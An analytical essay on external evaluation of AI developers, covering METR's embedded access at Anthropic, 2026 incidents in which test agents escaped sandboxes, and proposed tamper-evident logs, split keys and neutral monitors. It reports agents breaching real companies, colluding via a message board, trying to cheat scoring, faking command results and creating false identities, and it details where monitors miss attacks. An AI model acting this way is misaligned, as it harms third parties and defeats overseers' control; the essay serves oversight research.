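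Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 times or three times as fast.

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions, but it writes that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

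Anthropic says it redacted confidential information that could help other AI developers go faster. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic's reason is a serious one, since Amodei wants the whole industry to slow down and a published guide to faster AI research would speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, and an outsider can't tell which motive decided a particular case.

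Even so, the public learned something from METR's access. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of two. The central estimate in the private version of its report was just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November 5, agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of July 15 were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

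Anthropic could redact "any non-public information" from both November publications, which is much broader than the categories it had announced three weeks earlier. METR's access had begun two months before that announcement, which probably explains the difference. The new terms might not have protected much of the evidence from redaction. Under them, Anthropic could decide on its own to classify a fact that would speed up a competitor as confidential intellectual property. METR could object publicly but could not reveal the fact.

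In October, Anthropic had broader power to redact but redacted nothing, so the subject probably affected the redactions more than the terms did. Competitors would gain more from learning how Anthropic speeds up its research than from reading criticism of its monitoring. This is fairly encouraging for tests like those at Irregular and AISI, because evaluators can usually describe how a model attacked a real company without explaining how the developer built the model.

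### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators keep resident examiners inside the largest banks because a bank knows more about its own risks than any outsider does. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* gives other precedents for onsite inspection, including in nuclear power and meat production.

Supporters of onsite testing mostly argue that it gives evaluators deeper access. Onsite evaluators can check whether the company's monitors flag bad behaviour by its internal agents and whether anyone acts on the flags, which they couldn't see through an API. They can also question the people responsible when something looks odd. The developer can show them systems that it would consider too sensitive for remote access. After an incident, the evaluators can start sooner because they already know the systems and have a contract.

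Early results give this argument some support. One person found several vulnerabilities in three weeks, and Anthropic discovered its January break-in while gathering transcripts for METR. But evaluators can get some of this depth without working on the developer's own systems. For a review published in July, SecureBio received an unredacted risk report and 110 pages of supporting material, and Anthropic answered more than 70 follow-up questions over two months, according to 春夏冬.

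In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) rejects the banking comparison. Bank examiners work for the government, and a bank can't opt out of their oversight. METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation and know that the company can withdraw it. Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic published its terms, but nothing in 春夏冬's account suggests that METR can stay against the company's wishes.

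Anthropic would look bad if it publicly threw METR out, because it has signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. It could still keep that pledge by inviting a more agreeable evaluator. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring large developers to retain an outside auditor every year, but the developer still chooses whom to hire.

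The comparison has another weakness. Bank examiners report mostly in private, but their regulator can order a bank to change. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so its influence depends on what it publishes, and redactions weaken that influence more than secrecy weakens a bank examiner's.

Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges traces $10 million of METR's recent funding, through the RAND Corporation, to a grantmaker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, but admits having no proof that the money was meant for METR from the start.

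These ties are a good reason to bring in a second, less connected evaluator. They don't show that Amodei made the banking comparison in bad faith, as Gyges also charges. METR's October review suggests that METR can criticise Anthropic despite the ties, though a reviewer with fewer friends at the company might have been harsher.

By Anthropic's own definition, an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. But a team that needs Anthropic's laptops, offices and permission to do its work does depend on the company operationally, at least for this job. Anthropic also pays another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, directly. It would prefer the money to come from a pooled fund or the government, but neither source exists yet.

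Gyges's most practical objection is that METR has too few staff. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Anthropic's widened search for break-ins covered roughly 481 million transcripts, or about 80 million for each of METR's six embedded staff. They would have to rely on AI tools for most of the reading, as METR did at OpenAI with mixed results. Six people can do valuable work if they choose well what to examine, but they can't vouch for the material they leave out.

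In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, writing in a personal capacity, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies also don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Unlike bank examiners, who have established rules to apply, embedded evaluators mostly have to offer expert judgement, which outsiders can't assess properly without the evidence behind it.

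Irene Solaiman, the policy chief at Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Other researchers can't easily repeat an embedded assessment, because few will get the same access.

### Which tests suit the arrangement

Embedded work is most useful for examining things inside the company, such as its monitoring, its training process or the records of an incident. It also suits tests of especially sensitive versions of a model, including helpful-only versions and those whose internals the evaluator needs to study. The evaluator doesn't need a copy of the model or an access key on its own machines.

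It is less clear that hacking tests with the filters off should run on the developer's own systems. The developer and the outside testers could both watch the network log there, and the developer could cut off the sandbox's connection as well as the model's responses. But OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face from a test environment inside OpenAI, so a developer's own systems aren't necessarily safer. If all the tests moved inside, developers would also lose some of the variety that outside environments provide.

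METR's work at Anthropic doesn't yet show how well such tests would go. METR based its November assessment on records and interviews, and Brinsa reports that it neither asked for nor got a chance to try the unreleased models.

Tests with secret questions generally should not be run on the developer's own systems. An evaluator working through an API can mark the answers privately, but one working inside the company would have to mark them on a company machine or take the model's outputs offsite, which the security rules may forbid. Classified questions also should not be brought into an ordinary company office. Exploratory tests that might embarrass the developer are a poor fit too, at least until the contract specifies who can read the evaluators' notes.

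One organisation can do both kinds of work if it keeps the teams apart. Anthropic's terms already wall off the six embedded staff from the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Those colleagues could run tests with secret questions through the API while the embedded team examines the company's monitoring. But if the embedded team learned something that cast doubt on an outside test, the wall could keep it from warning the people running that test.

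## Would more access have meant earlier detection?

Evaluators who work inside a company and developers who want to watch outside tests both expect to notice trouble sooner if they can see more. The incidents of 2026 allow a rough check, because most published accounts of them include dates.

Before an incident comes to light, someone has to record it. Someone responsible needs the right to read that record, and then has to read it, recognise the problem and tell the people affected. Any of these stages can cause delay. More access helps when the right to read is missing, or when an extra record would make the problem easier to recognise. It helps little when the record is already available but nobody reads it.

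### Where the time went

For the earliest of the incidents Anthropic found in July, more than 95% of the delay in detection had passed before the company began searching its transcripts. The published dates show a similar split for the other delays.

| Incident | Who could read a record | Before anyone investigated | From investigating to recognising | From recognising to telling others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
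| Claude models in three organisations' systems, from April | Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | One day | Three days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6, January | Anthropic | Six to eight months | Not published | Not published |
| OpenAI models in Irregular's environment | Not published | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in AISI's test | AISI | Up to three days | An hour at most | Six days to OpenAI |
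| OpenAI models at Hugging Face, from July 11 | OpenAI | Eight days | One day | Same day |

Anthropic's delays therefore seem to have happened mostly because nobody read the records. The company also believed that the test machines were offline, so it had no particular reason to look for break-ins. Nothing in its account suggests that anyone denied it access to the transcripts.

The transcripts also contained signs that a reader could hardly have missed. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that it had reached a real website, and that it later counted 433 users and called them real. In the January run, the model accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's harness kept the run going, and the model tried to quit seven more times. A simple program that counted failed attempts to quit could have flagged this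 run without anyone reading the reasoning.

Anthropic reviewed a sample of transcripts after most tests, but has not said whether the sample included any of the seven affected runs. If a reviewer read one and did not flag it, some of the delay came from failing to recognize the problem. A reviewer could have missed it because the prompt said there was no internet access and OpenAI had not yet shown the industry what to look for.

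It is also unclear who held the network logs. If only Irregular had them, Anthropic might have found the open connection sooner with access to the logs, though it could also have run its own test of the connection.

The delay may have allowed further harm. Four Opus 4.7 runs attacked the same company, and in one of them the model found user accounts that Anthropic suspects other AI instances had created. If the runs happened one after another, reviewing the first one promptly could have prevented the rest. Anthropic has not said whether they overlapped.

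### What a random sample would have caught

Random sampling is a poor way to find rare incidents. If a reviewer reads a random share *p* of all runs, the chance of reading at least one of *k* affected runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. That chance depends on the share read and the number of affected runs, and hardly at all on the total number of runs.

| Affected runs | Chance of seeing at least one in a 5% sample | Share of runs to read for a 95% chance |
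|---|---|---|
| 1, as with Mythos 5's malicious package | 5% | 95% |
| 4, as with Opus 4.7 | 19% | 53% |
| 7, all of Anthropic's affected runs | 30% | 35% |

These figures are optimistic because they hold only if the reviewer recognises an attack on sight and the sample comes from a complete list of runs. Anthropic's list was incomplete in July, so even a reviewer who read every run on it would have missed the January incident.

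A 5% sample of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched would contain about 7,050 transcripts, some recording more than a day of work. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which examined the Hugging Face break-in, used roughly $400,000 worth of model access on about 1,300 transcripts, or around $300 each. At that price, reading the 5% sample as closely would cost over $2 million. Checking only whether a model had reached the internet would cost far less, but for that it makes more sense to run a program over every transcript, as Anthropic did in its second search.

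Reviewers can also improve a sample by choosing runs in which trouble is more likely. Models often overstepped their limits when they couldn't solve the task as intended. In ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the Hugging Face break-in, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, according to OpenAI. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on an improvised message board. If harmful runs followed the same pattern, and each task had the same number of runs, a reviewer could draw the entire 5% sample from the unsolved tasks and raise the chance of seeing a single affected run from 5% to about 21%, but would still probably miss it.

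### The burden of false alarms

A program that checks every run avoids the sampling problem but raises false alarms. Suppose it catches all six affected runs among the 141,006 and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It would raise about 141 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 25 would be real.

This is a reasonable workload for a review after the fact. If each alarm took half an hour to check, one person could get through them all in about two weeks. The greater danger is that the reviewer gets used to dismissing alarms. Anthropic found this problem in its training process, where automated monitors flagged flawed environments and human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives, so some of the environments stayed in use longer.

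A monitor that blocks actions during a run needs a much lower error rate, because it judges every action and a single mistake can end the run. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of actions, and its mistakes were independent, it would interrupt about 63% of harmless runs that lasted 1,000 actions. To interrupt only 1% of them, it could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 100,000. An evaluator could tolerate a higher rate if the monitor paused the run and asked a person before ending it, but someone would have to be available day and night.

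### Anthropic's tests of its monitors

Anthropic tested several monitors on the transcripts of its first three incidents. The most encouraging result came from the blocking monitors it built after July to detect attempts to escape a sandbox. Anthropic writes that they "reliably catch these behaviors", but does not give a false-alarm rate. Because it built these monitors after seeing the incidents, the test does not show how well they would catch unfamiliar behavior.

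The ordinary cyber filters from Anthropic's released models would also have stopped all three incidents, but by blocking the tests themselves, which is why Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking evaluations. One flagged turn is enough to end a session, and the filters reacted to the instructions at the start of each run, which openly described a hacking exercise. Even when Anthropic tested them on the model's actions alone, they flagged more than 40% of turns in each transcript, many before the model had reached the internet.

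A third system, the "auto mode" classifier from Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, blocks individual actions and lets the model try something else. It would have denied 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's. Anthropic expects it would have stopped the first two models' attacks. Anthropic had instructed the classifier to allow intended capture-the-flag activity, which may explain the low figure for the research model. Making a monitor tolerant enough for a hacking test can evidently cause it to miss real attacks.

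In a small number of reruns, Opus 4.7 generally gave up its attack on the real company after the classifier blocked an action, while Mythos 5 often tried a similar action and was blocked again. An evaluator could treat repeated blocks as a reason to end the run and call someone.

A monitor that reviews transcripts at a later stage would probably have missed one of the three incidents.

Some slower monitors can still be useful, because the affected runs each lasted 10 to 34 hours. In the most aggressive Opus 4.7 run, the model took roughly 1,800 actions on its intended target before it found the real company. It began downloading users' email addresses about 25 actions later, and deleted a user account about 70 actions after that. If the run's roughly 2,070 actions were evenly spaced, a monitor had about 7 to 25 minutes after the model found the company to prevent the download, and about 30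 to 90 minutes to prevent the deletion.

An hourly check would probably have come too late for the download, but might have saved the account. It could also use a larger model than an instant filter, review the run from the beginning and refer anything doubtful to a person. Mythos 5 gave more warning than Opus 4.7 because it tried to find money for a phone number and then had to find an email provider before it could publish its package. Even a check every few hours could have stopped some runs before they ended, although only an instant block can reliably prevent the first harmful action.

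### A test that OpenAI ran itself

The Hugging Face break-in is a useful comparison because OpenAI ran the test on its own systems and could read the prompts, reasoning, network records and sandbox settings without asking anyone.

ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI's sandboxes had no direct internet access, but the agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store that OpenAI hosted internally. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and used it to reach the internet. They also used it to leave messages for each other, although they were supposed to work separately.

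METR found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between July 8 and 13 and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they tried to learn how the automatic scoring worked so that they could cheat. By July 13 they had run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the agents ran on an internal research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

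OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop this, and its report gives their responses.

| Date | What staff or security tools noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI reports none |
| June 27 | An alert leads responders to ExploitGym agents that are using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network | On-call staff advise that the run need not stop |
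| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator control of Artifactory | OpenAI takes it offline, rebuilds it and resumes hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert reports unusual use of internal accounts | Responders begin stopping the runs five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside OpenAI | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, and the two companies connect their investigations |

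The date when OpenAI "noticed" therefore depends on which discovery counts. Some staff knew about forbidden internet access more than six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and the company's responders knew about the message board two weeks before the attack. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until July 20, nine days after they first extracted data from Hugging Face's servers. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes the earlier episodes as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI concedes that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

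The early warnings failed because people did not recognize their importance or pass them on. On June 27 somebody investigated the alert and correctly identified what the agents were doing, but judged it acceptable. During the response to the Artifactory break-in on July 5 and 6, the leaders of incident response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. A company can therefore have all the records without the relevant fact reaching the person who can stop the test.

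OpenAI was also lucky to get the alert on July 19, which came only because agents separately attacked OpenAI's own systems. That attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face. Without the alert, OpenAI might still have learned what happened from Hugging Face, because Hugging Face's own investigation had found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

The slow response to that alert also did harm. Less than three hours after the alert, the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security monitoring tool. One agent captured the flag in its exercise three minutes before responders began stopping the runs.

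OpenAI has since set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes when its monitors find something concerning. If on-call teams can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the activity. If these limits had applied on July 19, the runs would have stopped by about 13:03 UTC, well before the agents read the secrets at 14:43. The rule might have made an even greater difference on June 27, because staff had confirmed that the alert was real and would have been expected to pause the activity.

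Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner, without access to any of OpenAI's records. It cut off the agents on July 13, according to METR. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. SecurityBrief UK reports that Hugging Face's security system used a language model to separate significant signals from routine activity, and found the compromise by connecting several of those signals. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was safe.

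Hugging Face was watching the systems under attack, where a stranger's commands stand out more than they do in a hacking test. But the victims Anthropic had reached by July 30 had noticed nothing.

### How far the comparison goes

OpenAI's experience shows that complete access does not guarantee that a developer will notice an attack quickly, but it does not show that access makes no difference. OpenAI's agents escaped through unknown flaws, while Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open. OpenAI also ran tens of thousands of agents at once. Nobody ran the same test in an outside evaluator's environment. An outsider might have taken longer than nine days to discover the break-in, or might have stopped the test after the first alert in June.

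Access also helped OpenAI once it began investigating. Responders found the stolen Hugging Face credentials within about a day of the July 19 alert, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the files had belonged to an outside evaluator, the two companies might have taken longer to connect their investigations.

The dates on which OpenAI noticed each problem come from its own report. METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and the effectiveness of its investigation. METR's account of the July outage and the restart agrees with OpenAI's, but it can't confirm what OpenAI's staff knew in May or why they let the run continue in June.

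The records may also be less reliable than they look. METR found faked command results in about 7% of the transcripts it studied, all of them small tests that were easy to spot. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two organisations may be describing different logs, but an agent that can alter its own transcript could make an attack harder to recognise, however much access the reader has.

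The best evidence that a different kind of access could help is OpenAI's estimate that its new monitor, which examines both the model's reasoning and its actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI made this estimate in hindsight, and a page might not have led anyone to stop the run. An outside evaluator could use the same method only if the developer shared the model's reasoning, so the evaluator may need more access to detect an attack early, even if the developer doesn't.

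The AISI test is the most plausible case in which more access for the developers might have saved time. A live monitor at Anthropic that had been given the scope of the exercise could have spotted Mythos 5 creating false identities before AISI's alert on July 28. But Anthropic hadn't yet built its new blocking monitors, and until a few days earlier it had left months of its own transcripts largely unread, so it probably wouldn't have read a copy of AISI's either. Prompter notice from AISI would have shortened OpenAI's six-day wait without any extra access.

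## Logs that both sides can rely on

A developer can learn that a test has gone wrong without seeing its contents. To suspend a model, the developer needs to know which model and run are involved and that the run has touched a system it shouldn't have. It needs the transcript only later, to work out why it happened. The evaluator mainly wants to keep other information private, such as its questions, marking scheme and failed experiments.

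This eases the mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs something the other wants to hide, because the developer can settle for a few facts that the evaluator doesn't mind sharing. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) counts assurances among the information that one side may need. A developer may need assurance that nobody has changed a record, which reveals much less than the record itself would.

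Three arrangements could give the developer a warning while keeping most of the test private.

| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What the evaluator gives up | How fast a warning arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection feed: the evaluator sends its outside connections and any out-of-scope alerts | Addresses, times and the type of alert | Little, though addresses can hint at the task | Seconds to minutes |
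| Sealed transcripts: both sides agree what will trigger opening them | Nothing before the trigger, then the full text of the runs concerned | The secrecy of the opened runs | Only after something else sets off the trigger, plus hours or days to open them |
| Neutral monitor: an outside body reads everything and can stop a run | That a run has stopped, and a brief reason | Secrecy towards the monitor, and sole control of the test | Minutes with software and staff on call, much longer with a committee |

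### The connection feed

In an offline test, any successful connection other than the one to the model's API is a reason to stop, and the developer can act on it without knowing the prompt. During the first affected run, a feed like this would probably have exposed the open connection that led to Anthropic's July disclosures.

If the evaluator allows internet access, as AISI did in July, legitimate traffic fills the feed, so the evaluator has to add alerts from a monitor that has been given the scope of the exercise. The evaluator can also leave approved addresses out of the feed, which shortens it and hides some clues about the task.

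Alerts can reveal how the monitor works, and a developer that knows what triggers them could train a model to stay just below the threshold. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, has a similar problem when it shares measuring equipment with a plant's operator. Tolk and Zendel (2009), in *Considerations for Joint Use of Equipment*, advise disguising the signal when one sensor switches on another, such as a motion sensor that starts a camera, so that the operator can't learn how sensitive the trigger is. An evaluator could report only breaches of limits that both sides already know, and withhold the monitor's less certain findings.

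The evaluator should also send a message every minute or so when nothing has happened, because otherwise a broken monitor looks like a quiet test. Tolk and Zendel warn that a plant operator can learn from shared data when equipment has failed, and might take advantage. This risk matters less in an AI test if the model itself can't read the feed.

Nuclear inspectors have also worked out where to record data and when to share it. *An Analysis of Shared-Use Equipment for Safeguards* (Finch, Hamel and colleagues, 2019) describes a device that sends inspectors an exact, authenticated copy of the data from a plant's own instruments. Engineers install it as close to the sensor as possible, so there are few places where someone could alter the data before it is copied. The device was field-tested at Springfields in the UK. In an AI test, the equivalent place is a firewall outside the sandbox, where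 the agent can't edit the record.

The IAEA generally avoids sharing its data with operators, and when it does share measurements, it should wait until the operator has declared how much material it has. Every measurement contains some error, and an operator that saw the reading first could adjust its declaration to exploit it. After an AI incident, the developer and the evaluator could likewise each write down what their records show before seeing the other's.

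The comparison has limits. The IAEA treats its partner as a possible adversary with a state's resources, and keeps shared equipment under its own seal or a common seal that the operator may not open without an inspector present. An evaluator has no treaty behind it and depends on the developer for access. But evaluators can still learn from Tolk and Zendel's finding that adding authentication to finished equipment is expensive and sometimes impossible. They would do well to build it into their harnesses from the start.

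### How a tamper-evident log works

A connection feed is weak evidence if the evaluator can later edit the log behind it. The usual remedy is a chain of fingerprints, which *NovaFabric* (2026) traces to Haber and Stornetta's work on time-stamping documents. A fingerprint, or hash, is a short number that a program calculates from data. The same data always gives the same fingerprint, and changing even one character should give a completely different one.

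In a chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the fingerprint before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the function that calculates fingerprints. When a new entry arrives, the evaluator's program combines it with the previous fingerprint, applies H and stores the result. At regular intervals, the program sends the latest fingerprint to the developer, which can't recover the entries from it.

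To see what happens when someone alters an entry, suppose a toy log counts a sandbox's forbidden outside connections each hour. Starting from 123, the program computes each new fingerprint by multiplying the previous one by 37, adding the new count and keeping the last three digits. In the third hour, the model makes three connections, and the evaluator later changes that 3 to a 0.

| Hour | Original count | Original fingerprint | Altered count | Recalculated fingerprint |
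|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 551 | 0 | 551 |
| 2 | 0 | 387 | 0 | 387 |
| 3 | 3 | 322 | 0 | 319 |
| 4 | 0 | 914 | 0 | 803 |

If the evaluator sent the developer the fingerprint 914 after the fourth hour, the altered log no longer matches it. But if the evaluator last sent a fingerprint after the second hour, the developer would have 387, which matches both versions. Anything recorded since the last fingerprint can still be changed undetected, so the evaluator should send one every minute rather than once a day.

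*A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) points out that someone who controls a log's storage can change an entry and recalculate every later fingerprint. The altered log is then consistent by itself, but comparing it with the developer's copy exposes the change.

The toy function is also easy to cheat. The evaluator could bring the final fingerprint back to 914 by changing the fourth hour's count to 111. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which produces 256-bit fingerprints. Cryptographers designed these functions to make such a compensating change impractical to find.

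The evaluator should add a secret random number to each entry before fingerprinting it. Otherwise, the developer could guess a predictable entry, such as "0 connections", and check the guess against the fingerprint. Both sides also need proof of what was sent, so that neither can later claim the fingerprint was different. The evaluator can sign each fingerprint, and the developer can return a signed receipt.

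*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) tested this kind of log for AI agents by tampering with ten positions in a log of 10,000 events. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed changes to the final event because no later fingerprint depended on it. Sealing the events in batches of 100 exposed those changes too.

The researchers also tried keeping two versions of a log that shared a beginning and then diverged. An evaluator could do this to show one version to the developer and another to a reviewer. Each version passed every check on its own, and the researchers could expose the fork only by comparing the versions with fingerprints they had published elsewhere.

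The full system added little overhead, typically about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. At that rate, the run of 1,881 actions in Anthropic's disclosure would have needed about a megabyte of storage and less than a second of extra computing.

Bindschaedler and colleagues publish their fingerprints on a blockchain, a public record that no single company controls, at an estimated cost of $2.30 per 100,000 events. This suits parties that have not agreed on anyone to trust. The researchers accept that a simpler time-stamping service may be better for two organisations that have already agreed on an auditor. A developer and an evaluator have a contract, so they could name a third party to receive copies.

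### Finding one transcript among 141,006

When the evaluator wants to show the developer a single transcript from a chain, the developer has to repeat every later step to check that the transcript belongs to it, which could mean handling data from thousands of other runs. A tree of fingerprints, known as a Merkle tree, avoids this.

The program calculates a fingerprint for each transcript. It then combines the fingerprints in pairs, calculates a new fingerprint for each pair, and repeats the process until only one is left, the root. For the 141,006 runs Anthropic reviewed in its first search, the first round would leave 70,503 fingerprints, the second 35,252, and the 18th a single root. The evaluator sends the root to the developer and keeps the transcripts.

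If the evaluator later shows the developer one transcript, it also supplies the fingerprint that was paired with it in each round, about 18 in all. The developer calculates the transcript's fingerprint, combines it with the supplied ones in order, and checks whether the result matches the root it already holds. With SHA-256, the 18 fingerprints take up 576 bytes and reveal nothing useful about the other 141,005 transcripts.

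*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) presents a tree designed for a similar situation, in which outsiders check a log whose keeper they don't trust. The keeper must be able to prove that an entry is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with earlier versions. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) explains that the second proof shows that the keeper has only added entries, without changing or deleting any. A developer that holds Monday's root can therefore check on Friday that the log still contains everything from Monday.

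### What the log can miss

Fingerprints protect only what somebody has recorded. If an agent finds a connection that the firewall doesn't cover, the log has no record of that traffic, and every check still succeeds. An evaluator could also leave out an embarrassing run before calculating any fingerprints.

The developer can partly check the log for missing runs by comparing it with its own account records, but it has no such records for checking the network log.

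The log also preserves false entries. A sealed copy of Anthropic's prompts would still have contained the mistaken claim that the model was offline, and a command result that an agent had faked would stay in the log as if it were real. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that once an attacker controls the machine that keeps the log, only the entries made before then can be trusted. The program that calculates the fingerprints should therefore run on a machine that the agent can't reach.

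Tamper-evidence is still worth having because it settles disputes over whether anyone has tampered with the data. Tolk and Zendel write that if inspectors without adequate protections are asked this about their data, the only valid answer is "I don't know".

### Sealing transcripts and splitting the key

If the evaluator loses a transcript, its fingerprint in the log proves only that the transcript once existed. The two sides could keep a second copy that neither the developer nor a thief can read without a key. For a test through an API, the developer's server could encrypt each exchange as soon as it has replied. The EU code requires the evaluator's consent for this. The evaluator would also have to trust the developer not to keep an unencrypted copy.

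Whoever holds the key decides when to open the transcripts. An evaluator with sole control could refuse to open them after an embarrassing incident, and a developer with sole control could read them whenever it liked. The developer, the evaluator and a neutral third party can avoid both problems by splitting the key so that any two of them can open a transcript together.

The standard method is secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979. It works because two points determine a straight line. Suppose the key is 42. The program picks a secret slope at random, say 17, and draws the line that starts at 42 and rises by 17 at each step. The first holder receives the line's height after one step (59), the second after two (76) and the third after three (93).

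Together, the holders of 76 and 93 can work out that the line rises by 17 per step and follow it back to 42. The holder of 59 knows one point but not the slope, so the line could start anywhere. Real systems use far larger numbers and a form of arithmetic that wraps around, so that a single share gives no information about the key.

The evaluator already has its own copy of most transcripts, so its share is mainly a way to give or refuse consent. The developer and the evaluator can open a run without anyone else, but if the evaluator refuses, the developer has to persuade the neutral party. The neutral party's share also protects the evaluator. If the developer has withheld the model's reasoning from the evaluator but sealed it with the rest of the run, the evaluator and the neutral party can open it over the developer's objection.

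Each run should have its own key, because otherwise opening one run would open them all. Even for 141,006 runs, each holder's shares would take only about 4.5 megabytes. Agent Flight Recorder gives each event its own key, so an auditor can read three events out of a thousand without being able to read the rest. However, it derives those keys from a batch key, and anyone who obtains that key can read the whole batch. To delete a batch for good, its owner must also destroy the batch key.

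Requiring a second holder adds a delay, which depends mostly on how quickly people answer. If each holder responds within an hour 80% of the time, independently of the others, a developer that needs either of the other two shares will have one within an hour 96% of the time. If it needed both, it would have them within an hour 64% of the time. The holders would not have to debate each case if they agreed in advance on triggers, such as a forbidden connection or a complaint from a victim. They should also practise on a dummy transcript, since a damaged share is easier to replace before an incident.

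The developer must not wait for any of this before stopping the model. It can suspend the access key in response to an alert and open the transcript afterwards.

The greater weakness is that nobody can spot an incident in a transcript while it is sealed. Anthropic found its July incidents by searching everything it had kept, before it had evidence that any particular run had gone wrong. If the transcripts had been sealed, it would have needed a second holder's consent to open all 141,006 runs on a general suspicion. An agreement could instead require the evaluator to search its own copies whenever a new kind of incident comes to light elsewhere, and to open any matches. Sealed transcripts therefore work best alongside a connection feed, which can show when to open them.

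### A neutral body that can stop the test

Clinical trials have long had to keep results secret from a company while protecting people from harm. Some have used data monitoring committees since the early 1960s. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024) sets out their role. It is still a draft, according to Advarra's *The Data Monitoring Committee Charter Is Now a Strategic Governance Document*, so guidance from 2006 remains in place.

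The sponsor, usually the company that makes the drug, appoints the committee but should have no control over it. Often only the committee and its statistician can see how patients on the drug are doing compared with the others. The committee meets with the sponsor in open sessions to discuss matters such as recruitment, and discusses the comparative results in closed sessions. It then recommends whether to continue, change or stop the trial. If the committee has no concerns, its report can be a single sentence saying that the trial should continue as designed. Otherwise, it should give the sponsor only the data needed to make a decision.

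Keeping the results so far from the sponsor also protects it from suspicion. If it changes the trial because of news from elsewhere, nobody can suspect it of reacting to those results. Likewise, a developer that knows nothing about an outside test could keep improving its model without being suspected of fitting it to the test.

These committees can only recommend stopping a trial, and the sponsor decides. In a hacking test, a model can do serious harm while two organisations discuss a recommendation, so an AI monitor would need its own switch to pause the harness. The medical guidance usually requires less proof to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. A similar rule would be sensible for an AI monitor, which could pause a run on fairly weak evidence but require stronger evidence before ending it.

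Speed is the main difficulty. The FDA wrote in 2006 that annual meetings may be enough for some clinical trials, but an AI evaluator may have only two or three days to run thousands of simulations. For short trials, the agency suggested built-in pauses or independent people who can act quickly. An AI test could pause after its first 50 runs and again before anyone switches on internet access. Between pauses, the monitor would have to rely on software, with someone on call.

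The evaluator also has to trust the monitor with its secrets, because a censored transcript could hide what the monitor needs to see. The 2006 guidance recommends that committees know which patients received which treatment, since they may otherwise be unable to weigh risks against benefits. Similarly, a monitor that couldn't see the permitted targets would have trouble telling an authorised attack from a forbidden one. Classified tests would need a monitor with security clearance, and each extra reader increases the risk of a leak.

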